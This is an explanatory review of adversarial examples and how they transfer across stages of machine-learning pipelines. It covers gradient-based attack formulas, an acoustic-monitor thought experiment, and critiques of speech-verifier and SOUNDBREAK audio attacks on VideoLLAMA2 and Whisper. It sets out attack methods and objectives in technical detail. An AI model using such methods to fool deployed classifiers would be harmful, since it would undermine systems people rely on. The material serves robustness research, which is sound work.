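# Adversarial examples in multi-stage pipelines and their effect on later models the attacker never saw

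## Adversarial examples, pipelines and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one. An image classifier recognised a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognisers, face recognition systems and malware detectors.

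Most of that work studies attacks on one model at a time, but many deployed systems contain several. In a pipeline, several models or processing steps work in sequence on one input, such as sound from a microphone or images from a camera. An upstream model finds a sound or an object, and downstream models identify it, track it or act on it. An attacker may have a copy of only one of these models. If a change crafted against that model also harms later models the attacker never saw, testing each model separately understates the danger. If the change doesn't harm them, some alarming single-model results matter less than they seem to.

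### How an attacker makes one

The attacker first sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel of an image or any one sample of a recording. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent.

Within that budget the attacker wants the change that does most damage, and the model's own gradient points to it. Training a model means computing a loss J, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y, and then adjusting the model's weights θ to bring J down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how J would respond to a small change in each pixel of the input x. That list of slopes is the gradient, $\nabla_x J$. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

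$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step and needs one gradient computation.

Why should so small a change matter? Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the total by εmn. So with 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, each input contributes about 0.0001 and the total moves by 1. Random noise of the same size pushes up about as often as it pushes down, and its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed the contrast on handwritten digits. Noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth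 as strong brought accuracy to zero. (Hence the matched-noise control, a test with random noise of the same strength as the perturbation. Without one, nobody can tell whether the crafting did the harm or whether any disturbance would have.)

A single step assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way to the edge of the budget, which in a deep network they don't. The iterated attack takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

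$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The function $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared the two attacks on 50,000 photographs. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets lowered it little further until the noise began to destroy the picture. The iterated attack, which used steps of one brightness level out of 255, found finer changes and fooled the classifier more often, at least for budgets below 48 levels.

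In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the iterated attack as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and started it from random points inside the budget. They tried 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The attack ended in many different places, but the final losses were almost the same, so they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies the method to several models at once.

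The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong output, so they replace y with that label and change the input to decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Both attacks need the gradient of a particular model, and the obvious way to get it is to have a copy of that model.

### Three ways to wire models together

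*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) observes that most production systems, in areas such as video analytics, driving, content moderation and surveillance, are still pipelines of specialised models, though large language models have moved some applications towards a single model that does everything. In a pipeline, how a perturbation can reach a later model depends on that model's input.

In a series, the later model takes the earlier one's output as input. In face tracking for augmented reality, for example, one model finds the face, the next marks landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and another judges the expression. If the expression model receives only landmark positions, a pattern in the pixels can affect it only by causing misplaced landmarks. A relayed effect is harm that arises because a later model receives a wrong output from an earlier one.

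A gate is an early model that decides whether later models run at all. If the gate lets a signal through, the later model reads the same signal the gate read. In dictation software, for example, a voice activity detector discards the silent stretches of a recording, and the speech recogniser processes the rest. A perturbation can have a direct effect on the recogniser, meaning harm that arises because the recogniser reads the perturbed signal itself. It can also cause the gate to discard the recogniser's input. Li and colleagues describe gates that forward an input, drop it or route it to one of several branches, according to the predicted label, a confidence threshold or the shape of the data. Some language-model services have a similar design, in which a cheap model answers first and a decision module calls a stronger model only if the first answer looks doubtful.

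A shared encoder is a pretrained network whose features several downstream models use as input. For example, a photo app might run each new picture through one large network, store the resulting list of numbers, and let small separate models use that list to search, group similar shots and flag unwanted content. These models receive neither the pixels nor one another's decisions. They all depend on the same features, so any distortion of those features reaches all of them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a car detector on the frozen features of a very large network and found small changes to pictures of cars that made the detector miss them. They had only one model on top of the features, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second model would have failed on the same pictures.

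Real systems mix these wirings. In the traffic-monitoring pipeline that Li and colleagues study, an object detector draws boxes around cars and sends the crops to a number-plate reader. The detector decides where each box goes, but the pixels inside come from the original image. A perturbed frame can therefore cause plate-reading errors through both a badly placed box and the altered pixels inside it.

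### An acoustic monitor

A microphone on a street corner might feed a sound detector that runs all the time and cuts out a clip whenever something stands out from the background. An event classifier then labels each clip as, say, breaking glass, a siren or a barking dog, and the system sends an alert if the label is on a list. This is a gate wiring. The most similar published system is probably the wildlife camera trap, where one model detects an animal and another identifies the species.

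Suppose an attacker has a copy of the sound detector and nothing else. The attacker might perturb the sound of breaking glass so that the detector ignores it. If that works, the monitor has failed completely, but the event classifier has made no mistake because it never ran. The attacker might instead perturb background noise so that the detector passes it on as a clip. The classifier then runs on a signal crafted against a different model, and may or may not give the clip an alarming label. If the attacker perturbs the sound of breaking glass but fails to fool the detector, the classifier receives a damaged version of that sound.

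These outcomes show why component-level results, which concern one model's output, should be reported separately from system-level results, which concern the final behaviour of the whole monitor. The two can move in opposite directions, because the more reliably an attack silences the detector, the fewer perturbed clips the classifier receives.

A small design change alters the routes. If the classifier's only input were a summary from the detector, such as the event's loudness and duration, the two models would be in series. If both models used features from the same pretrained audio network, they would share an encoder.

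### Ordinary transfer and cross-stage transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it is crafted on one model and also fools another. In ordinary transfer, both models do the same task, such as classifying images. In cross-stage transfer, a perturbation crafted only against an upstream model harms a downstream model, which usually does a different task.

The early history, from 2013 to 2017, is almost entirely about ordinary transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 with digit classifiers. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and gave one network the examples crafted against the other. It got 5.9% of them wrong, against 2.4% under random noise of the same strength. When they raised the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rates became 43% and 2.7%. The idea of a surrogate, a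 model the attacker owns and uses in place of an inaccessible target, also dates from 2013, when *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) was first published. It describes an attacker who trains a surrogate on labels assigned by the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then used surrogates trained with only 800 queries to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the attacked inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved to large networks and photographs. Untargeted examples crafted on one network reduced the accuracy of others to between 5% and 39%, though at distortions of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Targeted examples crafted on a single network almost never made another network output the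 chosen label. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, showed that even ordinary transfer can fail by building a variant of the digit data on which examples did not transfer between two simple kinds of model.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples transfer between two models "so long as both models were trained to perform the same task". *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes that the two models typically share a set of labels as well. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, ranked transfer between different tasks as the hardest kind and knew of no method that achieved it. Since then, *LAMP* (2026), for example, has described perturbations learned on a pretrained model that work against image-and-text models without prior knowledge of their architectures or tasks. But most of the evidence on transfer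 still comes from pairs of models that perform the same task, so it does not necessarily apply to a pipeline.

The usual explanations of why adversarial examples transfer depend on the models sharing a task. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an input must move before a model changes its answer, and found that two models trained on the same data tend to switch at nearly the same place. Another explanation concerns how closely the two models' gradients align. But a sound detector decides whether there is a sound at all, while an event classifier decides whether it is glass or a siren. Measurements on pairs of digit classifiers don't show how close those two decision boundaries are.

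The way a pipeline's stages are connected also affects how an attack on one stage changes the output of later ones. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), which studies chains of language models, points out that a later, stronger model may correct the errors an attack causes in earlier ones. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines whether the reasoning stage in robot-control models reduces, passes on or amplifies a perturbation, and attributes the differences between three such models to their architecture. An attack can also make a later model fail without transferring to it. For example, if an attack causes an earlier stage to send a licence-plate reader a crop of empty road, the reader will fail however robust it is.

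In audio, researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples transfer even between models that do the same task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, transferred adversarial recordings from an open speech recogniser to commercial ones such as Microsoft's. They were responding to a survey from about the same time, which had found that such attacks "almost universally fail". Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to recordings in which the target phrase had left too weak a trace, not to any built-in resistance in speech recognition. Given this disagreement, transfer between models with different tasks, such as a detector and a classifier, cannot be assumed either way.

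### What the attacker may know

A model is unseen if the attacker crafts the perturbation without using its weights, outputs or identity. Which models count as unseen depends on what the attacker starts with, as the acoustic monitor shows.

| The attacker has | Source of the perturbation | Unseen models in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage | Losses of the detector and classifier together | None |
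| Only the first stage | Gradient of the sound detector | The event classifier |
| Only the last stage | Gradient of the event classifier | The sound detector, which the clip must still get past |
| Only the encoder | Change in the encoder's features | Both, if both read that encoder |
| Only a surrogate | Gradient of the attacker's own model | Both, if the monitor's answers did not help to train the surrogate |

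An attacker with access to every stage can search for one input that defeats them all. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* does this for image classifiers by maximising the equally weighted average of their losses. Such an attack is a good way to find the worst case, but it cannot show that harm spreads to an unseen model, because the attacker has seen every model.

The usual terms "white-box", "black-box" and "grey-box" obscure some of these distinctions. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. A black-box attacker, as Yuan and colleagues define the term, sees only the model's outputs. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Chen and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows some modules of a speech system but not others, while Li and colleagues use it for one who knows how the parts connect and can query each of them, but doesn't have their weights.

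"Unseen" is a stricter condition than "black-box". *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes a procedure in which the attacker queries the remote model, trains a surrogate on its outputs and crafts the perturbation on the surrogate. The remote model is not unseen in the strict sense, because its outputs have shaped the attack. The same is true of the Amazon and Google results. Liu and colleagues came closer to the unseen case when they attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier, without querying it to build a surrogate and without knowing its model, training data or full set of labels. Their examples still fooled it, but Clarifai performed the same task, image classification, as the networks on which they had crafted the attack.

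## When a perturbation against one model also harms another

Suppose an attacker crafts a perturbation from one model's gradient, and a second model receives the same perturbed input. If the perturbation is small, we can estimate how much it harms the second model with a short calculation. The models don't need to share labels, so the calculation applies to a sound detector and an event classifier as well as to two image classifiers.

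### The first-order account

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two models' losses at the same clean input x. To estimate how a small perturbation δ changes model 2's loss, multiply the change in each input value by the slope there and add up the results:

$$J_2(x+\delta) - J_2(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i\, g_{2,i}$$

The estimate is first-order, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope around x. A sign attack on model 1 sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$, so it raises model 2's loss by about

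$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{1,i})\, g_{2,i}$$

An attacker who had model 2's gradient would match its signs instead and gain $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_{2,i}|$, which is, to first order, the most that any perturbation within the budget can gain. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this comparison for several kinds of budget.

An example input has four values, with ε = 0.1, $g_1$ = (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and $g_2$ = (1, 1, 2, −1). The attack on model 1 lowers the second value by 0.1 and raises the other three by 0.1. Model 2's loss rises by 0.1 × (1 − 1 + 2 − 1) = 0.1. The best attack on model 2 would raise it by 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 0.5, so the attack on model 1 causes a fifth of the possible increase.

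Researchers often measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 0.55. Demontis and colleagues show that the cosine equals the share of the harm that transfers exactly when the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. Under that budget, the attacker moves along $g_1$, and most of the change goes into the first and third values, where the two models agree. A sign attack has a different budget, so the cosine does not give the share that transfers. It changes every value by the same amount, including the fourth, which model 1 barely responds to and model 2 responds to in the opposite direction.

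For a budget on each pixel or sample, then, the measure to use is the transferred share itself:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{1,i})\, g_{2,i}}{\sum_i |g_{2,i}|} = 1 - 2d$$

Here d is the fraction of model 2's total sensitivity, $\sum_i |g_{2,i}|$, that lies where the signs disagree. In the example d is 2/5, which gives a share of 0.2. If d is more than one half, the attack on model 1 improves model 2's performance. The share also depends on the direction of transfer. A sign attack crafted on model 2 would gain 0.35 of a possible 0.65 on model 1, or 54%, even though the cosine is the same in both directions.

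Random signs leave the loss unchanged on average, but a single random pattern usually raises or lowers it. Of the sixteen possible sign patterns in the example, eight raise model 2's loss by at least 0.1, so a random pattern does at least as well as the transferred attack half the time. On longer inputs, random patterns are less effective relative to the maximum. If the entries of $g_2$ are of similar size, a typical random pattern over n inputs changes the loss by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the maximum. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second that is 0.8%, and a transferred share of a fifth would be about 25 times as much. Weak alignment can therefore do real damage, which a matched-noise control reveals.

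### Direct and relayed effects

Write z for the upstream output and $J_2(x, z)$ for the loss of a downstream model that reads both the signal and z. The chain rule splits the change in that loss into two parts:

$$\Delta J_2 \approx \underbrace{\delta \cdot \frac{\partial J_2}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\Delta z \cdot \frac{\partial J_2}{\partial z}}_{\text{relayed}}, \qquad \Delta z \approx F\delta$$

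The matrix F contains the derivatives of the upstream output with respect to the signal. The direct part is the harm the perturbed signal would do if the upstream output stayed correct. The relayed part is the error in the upstream output times the later model's sensitivity to that output. If the later model is in series and receives only the upstream output, there is no direct part. A later model behind a gate has no relayed part as long as the gate's decisions stay the same.

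Suppose the sound detector passes the event classifier a loudness estimate along with the clip. The attack lowers the estimate by 0.2, and the classifier's loss rises by 3 for every unit the estimate falls, so the relayed effect is 0.6. If the direct effect is 0.1, as in the four-value example, most of the harm comes through the wrong loudness estimate. The attacker chose δ to distort the detector's output, so the relayed harm depends on whether the classifier is sensitive to that error, and the two models don't need to have similar gradients.

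An experimenter can measure the parts separately by giving the later model the perturbed signal with the clean upstream output, then the clean signal with the attacked output. If the two increases in loss don't add up to the increase from the full attack, the effects interact in a way the linear formula leaves out.

When downstream models share an encoder, each model's gradient with respect to the input includes the encoder's derivatives as a factor. Input patterns that strongly change the encoder's features therefore tend to show up in every downstream gradient, even when the tasks have little in common.

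### Where the linear estimate fails

The gradient becomes unreliable over large steps, so the iterated attack keeps recomputing it. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph in the direction that should have made a network more confident of the correct label. The network still began to misclassify it, and after a much smaller change than in a random direction. They attributed this to the gradient changing direction sharply as the distortion grows.

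Thresholds make the first-order estimate fail even for tiny steps. Demontis and colleagues examined a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. One node tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. An attack crafted on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. The slope of such a test is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the formula predicts no harm. The same is true of a gate that compares a detector's score with a cut-off.

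Cropping causes a similar problem. If an attack shifts a detector's box by ten pixels, the number-plate reader receives different content at every position in its input. The budget ε limits how much the camera frame can change, but not how much the crop can. If the detector drops the box, the plate reader has no input and there is no loss to differentiate.

### Why gradients align

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity between separately trained models' gradients to the training data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards any useful feature, including patterns too faint for a person to see. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same faint patterns,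 and a perturbation that flips those patterns harms both.

To check that such features carry real information, they altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule picked each new class from the old one, so that the visible content pointed to a wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%. They also trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. The architectures that learned most from it were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by attacks made against the original network. This pattern is consistent with shared features, although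 five architectures is a small sample.

A perturbation may be less likely to carry over between pipeline stages that learned in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are much less useful outside supervised learning, for example to networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one style of training.

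A newer explanation starts from superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a change meant for one feature disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference and transfer when two networks have arranged their features alike. They tested this on small artificial networks by varying the correlations in the training data. With independent inputs, each training run produced its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred between runs. With inputs correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. With a pattern of correlation across all the classes, the arrangement was nearly the same every time, and 98% transferred. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts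 produced no adversarial examples. Image classifiers also arranged their classes similarly from one training run to the next, but these transfer figures come from the artificial networks. Stevinson and colleagues treat superposition as one sufficient cause among several. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, an ordinary image network, that support a causal role for superposition.

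An attack can transfer between two models whose gradients point in different directions, as long as the models have some harmful directions in common. If an attack can succeed with only a fraction α of the largest possible first-order gain, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions will succeed (44 for α = 0.15). On the first of two fully connected digit networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, about 25 of which also fooled the second network. With two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 transferred, so the number of shared directions depends on the kind of network. The perturbations were large, about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

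Demontis and colleagues tested alignment itself. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits, without querying the targets, and used six types of classifier. The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the damage of an attack on the target itself. Simpler, strongly regularised surrogates worked better on average, because their losses were smoother and varied less with the training sample. The size of the target's gradient mattered too, since it limits the harm from any small perturbation, whichever surrogate it comes from. They confirmed the main findings on Android malware. (This is also why some defences train models to have dissimilar gradients.)

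In Liu and colleagues' tests on photographs, untargeted attacks transferred well between five large networks even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. Part of the explanation may be that in an image with many thousands of values, a cosine close to zero can still be far above chance. But the distortions were also large, and at that range the position of the decision boundaries probably matters more than the gradient at the original image. Liu and colleagues varied a picture of an anemone fish along one network's gradient and along a random direction. The regions in which the five networks labelled it correctly had closely matching outlines, and three of the networks made the same first mistake, "orange", though this was only one two-dimensional slice through one picture. Tramèr and colleagues provide firmer evidence, but only for digits. An image had to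 move 1.64 units to cross one network's boundary, and another network's boundary was on average only 0.32 units from that point, so an attack that goes slightly past the first boundary can fool both networks.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) objects that transfer often works in only one direction, even though similarity between boundaries is symmetric. It proposes a narrower condition, which is that a single adversarial example transfers if the clean and perturbed inputs lie on different sides of one of the target model's boundaries. This is true almost by definition, but it is a useful reminder that a rise in loss causes an error only when the input was close enough to a boundary.

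### When the tasks differ

All the alignment experiments above used pairs of models that performed the same task. The first-order formula and the limit set by the size of the target's gradient apply unchanged when the tasks differ, because neither involves comparing labels.

The boundary explanation mostly does not carry over to models that use different labels. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations, but the proof assumes that they rarely give the same input different labels. A sound detector and an event classifier have no labels in common. Tramèr and colleagues found a perturbation that can be computed without a model, by shifting each digit along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. It cut the accuracy of four kinds of model from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%. But that line depends on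 how people sorted the images. Sorting the same digits by the thickness of the pen stroke would have produced different averages, and therefore a different attack.

Shared features are a middle case, because two models that receive audio from the same microphone may rely on the same faint pattern, but only if it helps with both tasks. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models that each use a separate part of the input, so an attack made specifically for one has no effect on the other. A detector that relies on low frequencies and a classifier that relies on high ones would come close to this.

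Work on multi-task models, which produce several outputs from one input, suggests that an attack on one task often harms others, but that the attacker can avoid this. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reports that attacks on one task affect others because the tasks are related, and uses this to attack a task indirectly. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead aims to damage one task while preserving the rest. To first order, this requires a δ that raises one task's loss and is perpendicular to the gradients of the others, and an input with thousands of values allows many such perturbations. An attacker who wants broad damage can drop the task loss altogether. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) describes perturbations that reduce the variation in a network's internal feature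 maps, which degraded classification, object detection, segmentation and text detection.

In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present what is probably still the theory that best fits a pipeline. They measure harm by how far a model's output moves, so the theory can cover two models with quite different outputs. Their main score takes how far an attack made against one model moves the other model's output, and divides it by how far the worst attack on that other model would move it. They prove that, for small perturbations, generalised forms of this score and a companion score for direction together determine how closely a simple rescaling and mixing of one model's outputs can reproduce the other model's gradients.

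The experiments also covered language models, which all started from the same pretrained network, BERT, and learned to classify different kinds of text. Attacks crafted on a model trained on IMDB film reviews kept 0.743 of their effect on a model trained on another set of film reviews, 0.562 on one trained on Yelp reviews, 0.295 on one trained on AG news articles, and 0.028 on one trained on a dataset called Fake. Transfer fell steeply as the texts became less similar, even though the shared starting point may have helped the attacks.

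For the acoustic monitor, the theorem suggests that perturbations transfer more easily from the detector to the classifier than the other way. Suppose the detector's score were one minus the classifier's probability for "background". Any perturbation that changed the detector's score would then also change the classifier's output, but a perturbation could change the classifier's label from "glass" to "siren" without affecting the detector's score. Two separately trained networks would match like this only roughly, and perhaps only on natural recordings. Speech models that perform different tasks on the same recording allow a direct test.

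## Speech models with different tasks that hear the same recording

A telephone bank might send a caller's voice to both a speech recogniser, which writes down the words, and a speaker verifier, which checks that the voice belongs to the account holder. Neither model needs the other's output, so if a perturbation crafted against the recogniser also disturbs the verifier, the harm is a direct effect. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this combination of tasks in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, and they call the disturbance identity drift.

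### A recogniser attack scored by two speaker verifiers

The attacker in this experiment had full access to DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. For each of the 109 English speakers in a collection called VCTK, Dar and colleagues took one clean clip and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 target phrases, which ranged from "yes" to sentences of about twenty words. They searched for the perturbation δ that minimises

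$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathrm{CTC}(x+\delta,\ y_t)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, the CTC term is small when DeepSpeech's output spells the target phrase $y_t$, and c sets the balance between them. The formula includes no speaker model, so the verifiers were unseen. It also has no fixed budget ε, so a phrase that is hard to force can result in a louder perturbation.

Dar and colleagues then gave the perturbed clips to two verifiers, ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet. A verifier turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and accepts two recordings as coming from the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. The true match rate is the share of same-speaker pairs it accepts, here at a threshold that also accepts 0.1% of different-speaker pairs. The table lists results for ten of the phrases, in order of length.

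| Target phrase | Characters | Clips scored | ECAPA | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| open the door | 13 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| do go big bag dig | 17 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| call emergency services | 23 | 109 | 97% | 98% |
| shhh she sees the sea fish | 26 | 109 | 99% | 100% |
| glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf | 34 | 95 | 84% | 96% |
| pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs | 39 | 95 | 86% | 95% |
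| the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog | 44 | 109 | 91% | 98% |
| just before twilight the wizard… | 108 | 81 | 44% | 72% |
| quantum driven flux engines… | 123 | 47 | 68% | 74% |

For the sentence about the wizard, ECAPA accepted 36 of 81 speakers and the ResNet accepted 58. With so few clips, ECAPA's rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but it is far from 100%. The result is similar on a second measure, d′, which is the gap between the average same-speaker and different-speaker scores divided by their typical spread. ECAPA's d′ fell from 9.68 for "yes" to 3.07 for the wizard sentence.

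Each same-speaker pair consisted of a clip and its own perturbed copy. Without the perturbation the two would be identical, and any verifier would accept them. In real use, a verifier compares a new recording with one made weeks or months earlier, and these differ even without an attack. They therefore start closer to the rejection threshold, and the same perturbations might cause more rejections than the table shows. All the errors were rejections of the rightful speaker, and the results do not show that an attacker could pass as somebody else.

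### Phonetics, length and loudness

Dar and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to the sounds in the target phrase. They argue that fricatives (such as "s" and "sh"), affricates (such as "j") and contrasts between stop consonants (such as "b" and "p") make a speaker's identity unstable, while phrases rich in vowels preserve it.

Their own table is hard to reconcile with phonetics as the main cause. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of fricatives, yet the match rates were 99% and 100%. "Do go big bag dig" is a series of stops with few vowels, and both verifiers accepted every speaker. "Yes" and "call emergency services" have the same ratio of vowels to consonants, one to two, but only the longer phrase caused any rejections. If phonetics were the main cause, the short phrases full of difficult consonants should have noticeably lowered the match rates.

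Length fits the results better, though not perfectly. "Glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" did more harm than the longer sentence about the quick brown fox. It was probably also harder to force on DeepSpeech, since only 95 of its clips were scored, against 109 for the fox sentence, and the missing clips are most likely failed attacks. Perhaps unusual words and long sentences both require a stronger perturbation, and that strength causes the damage. If so, phonetics could still matter indirectly, by making some phrases harder to force.

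The noise levels support this reading. Dar and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios from about 40 decibels for the quietest perturbations to about 15 for the loudest. At the loud end, the match rate for the wizard sentence and one other long phrase fell below 53%. Going from 40 to 15 decibels makes the perturbation about 18 times as large in amplitude, which by the first-order account does about 18 times the harm even if the two models' gradients are no better aligned. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) required at least 27 decibels to keep its perturbations nearly imperceptible, so the worst results in Dar and colleagues' tests probably come from perturbations that a listener would notice.

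The failed attacks also distort the comparison between phrases. Only 47 clips remain for the longest sentence in the table, presumably the ones that were easiest to attack, which might be why its match rate is higher than the wizard sentence's. The threshold adds more noise: if Dar and colleagues set it separately for each phrase, as the pair counts suggest, the longest sentence's threshold depends on about two of its 2,162 different-speaker pairs (0.1%).

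The paper reports no matched-noise control, so it is unclear how much of the drift random noise at 15 decibels would have caused. The experiment shows that an attacker who optimises only against a recogniser can produce audio that makes two unseen verifiers reject the right person. However, the optimisation may have contributed nothing beyond loudness. The agreement between ECAPA and the ResNet doesn't rule this out, because random noise would also affect both.

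### Equally loud perturbations can do very different harm

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on loudness. The researchers attacked VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound, by changing only the audio. They tried six attack objectives individually and all six together. Each attack produced a single ten-second perturbation, which they added to every recording. They then added the same perturbations to read speech and tested it on Whisper, a speech recogniser not used in the attacks.

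| What the attack tried to do | Signal-to-noise ratio | Success on VideoLLAMA2 | Success on Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | −11.5 dB | 10% | 98% |
| Change the audio encoder's features | −1.8 dB | 89% | 97% |
| Draw attention away from the video | −1.0 dB | 19% | 18% |
| Randomise attention | 0.1 dB | 17% | 11% |
| Draw attention to the audio | 0.3 dB | 56% | 9% |
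| Change the hidden states | 0.6 dB | 15% | 7% |
| All six together | −6.2 dB | 96% | 67% |

The shape of a perturbation matters a good deal, even for an unseen model with a different task. The attacks on the encoder's features and on attention to the video were almost equally loud, but Whisper failed on 97% of recordings under one and 18% under the other. The combined attack was louder than both and succeeded on 67%. Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion. That fits the first row of the table, since noise with 14 times the energy of the recording would ruin almost any transcript, but it doesn't fit these three results. Hussain and colleagues did not test random noise, so the table compares crafted perturbations only with one another.

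These perturbations are all far too loud to count as slight. At a ratio of 0 decibels, the perturbation has as much energy as the recording.

The table also shows that an attack's success on the attacked model poorly predicts its harm to other models. The attack that failed most often on VideoLLAMA2 did the most damage to Whisper, while the attack that drew attention to the audio fooled VideoLLAMA2 more than half the time but barely affected Whisper.

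*SOUNDBREAK* is better known for the opposite finding, that attacks transfer poorly between models that take in both sound and video. A perturbation learned on VideoLLAMA2 succeeded on 10.3% of questions on that model, 4.6% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. But this test used the first attack in the table, which hardly worked on its own target, so there was little success to transfer. The feature attack would have been a stronger test. Hussain and colleagues measured how far it moved the features of PANNs, a network trained to tag everyday sounds. The similarity between clean and perturbed features fell to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the encoder they had attacked. They did not check whether the tags changed.

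### Waveforms and spectrograms

Speech models can receive the same recording in different forms. Some take the waveform, a list of raw air-pressure samples. Others take a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band contains over time. The usual spectrogram discards the exact timing of the waves within each short frame and merges neighbouring frequencies. Converting the waveform to a spectrogram may therefore remove almost all of a perturbation that depends on exact timing.

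In *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, Tian, Long and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between waveform and spectrogram models that classify city sounds such as sirens and drills. They used one-second clips and a perturbation budget of 0.01. Attacks built on a waveform model succeeded 96% of the time against waveform models and 19% of the time against spectrogram models. Attacks built on a spectrogram model succeeded 89% of the time against spectrogram models and 24% of the time against waveform models.

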